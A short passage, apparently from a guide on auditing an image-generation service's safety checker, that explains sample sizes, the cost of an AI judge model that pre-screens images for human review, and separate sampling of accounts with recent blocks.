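A much smaller sample of 1,000 images would have about a 35% chance of including no prohibited images.

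The judge can reduce the amount of labelling people do. Running it on the sample of 10,000 images costs $200, at $20 per 1,000. With the same error rates as before, it would flag about nine of the ten prohibited images and 500 permitted ones, so people would review about 509 images instead of 10,000. Prohibited images that both models miss would go unnoticed, so people should still label part of the sample without the judge's help.

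The operator should sort the misses by category and style. If most are sketches, for example, it can send every sketch to the judge while it retrains the checker. A random sample will contain few images from users who deliberately evade the checker, because those users generate little of the traffic. The operator can take a second sample from accounts with several recent blocks, but should report those results separately because they don't represent the whole service.
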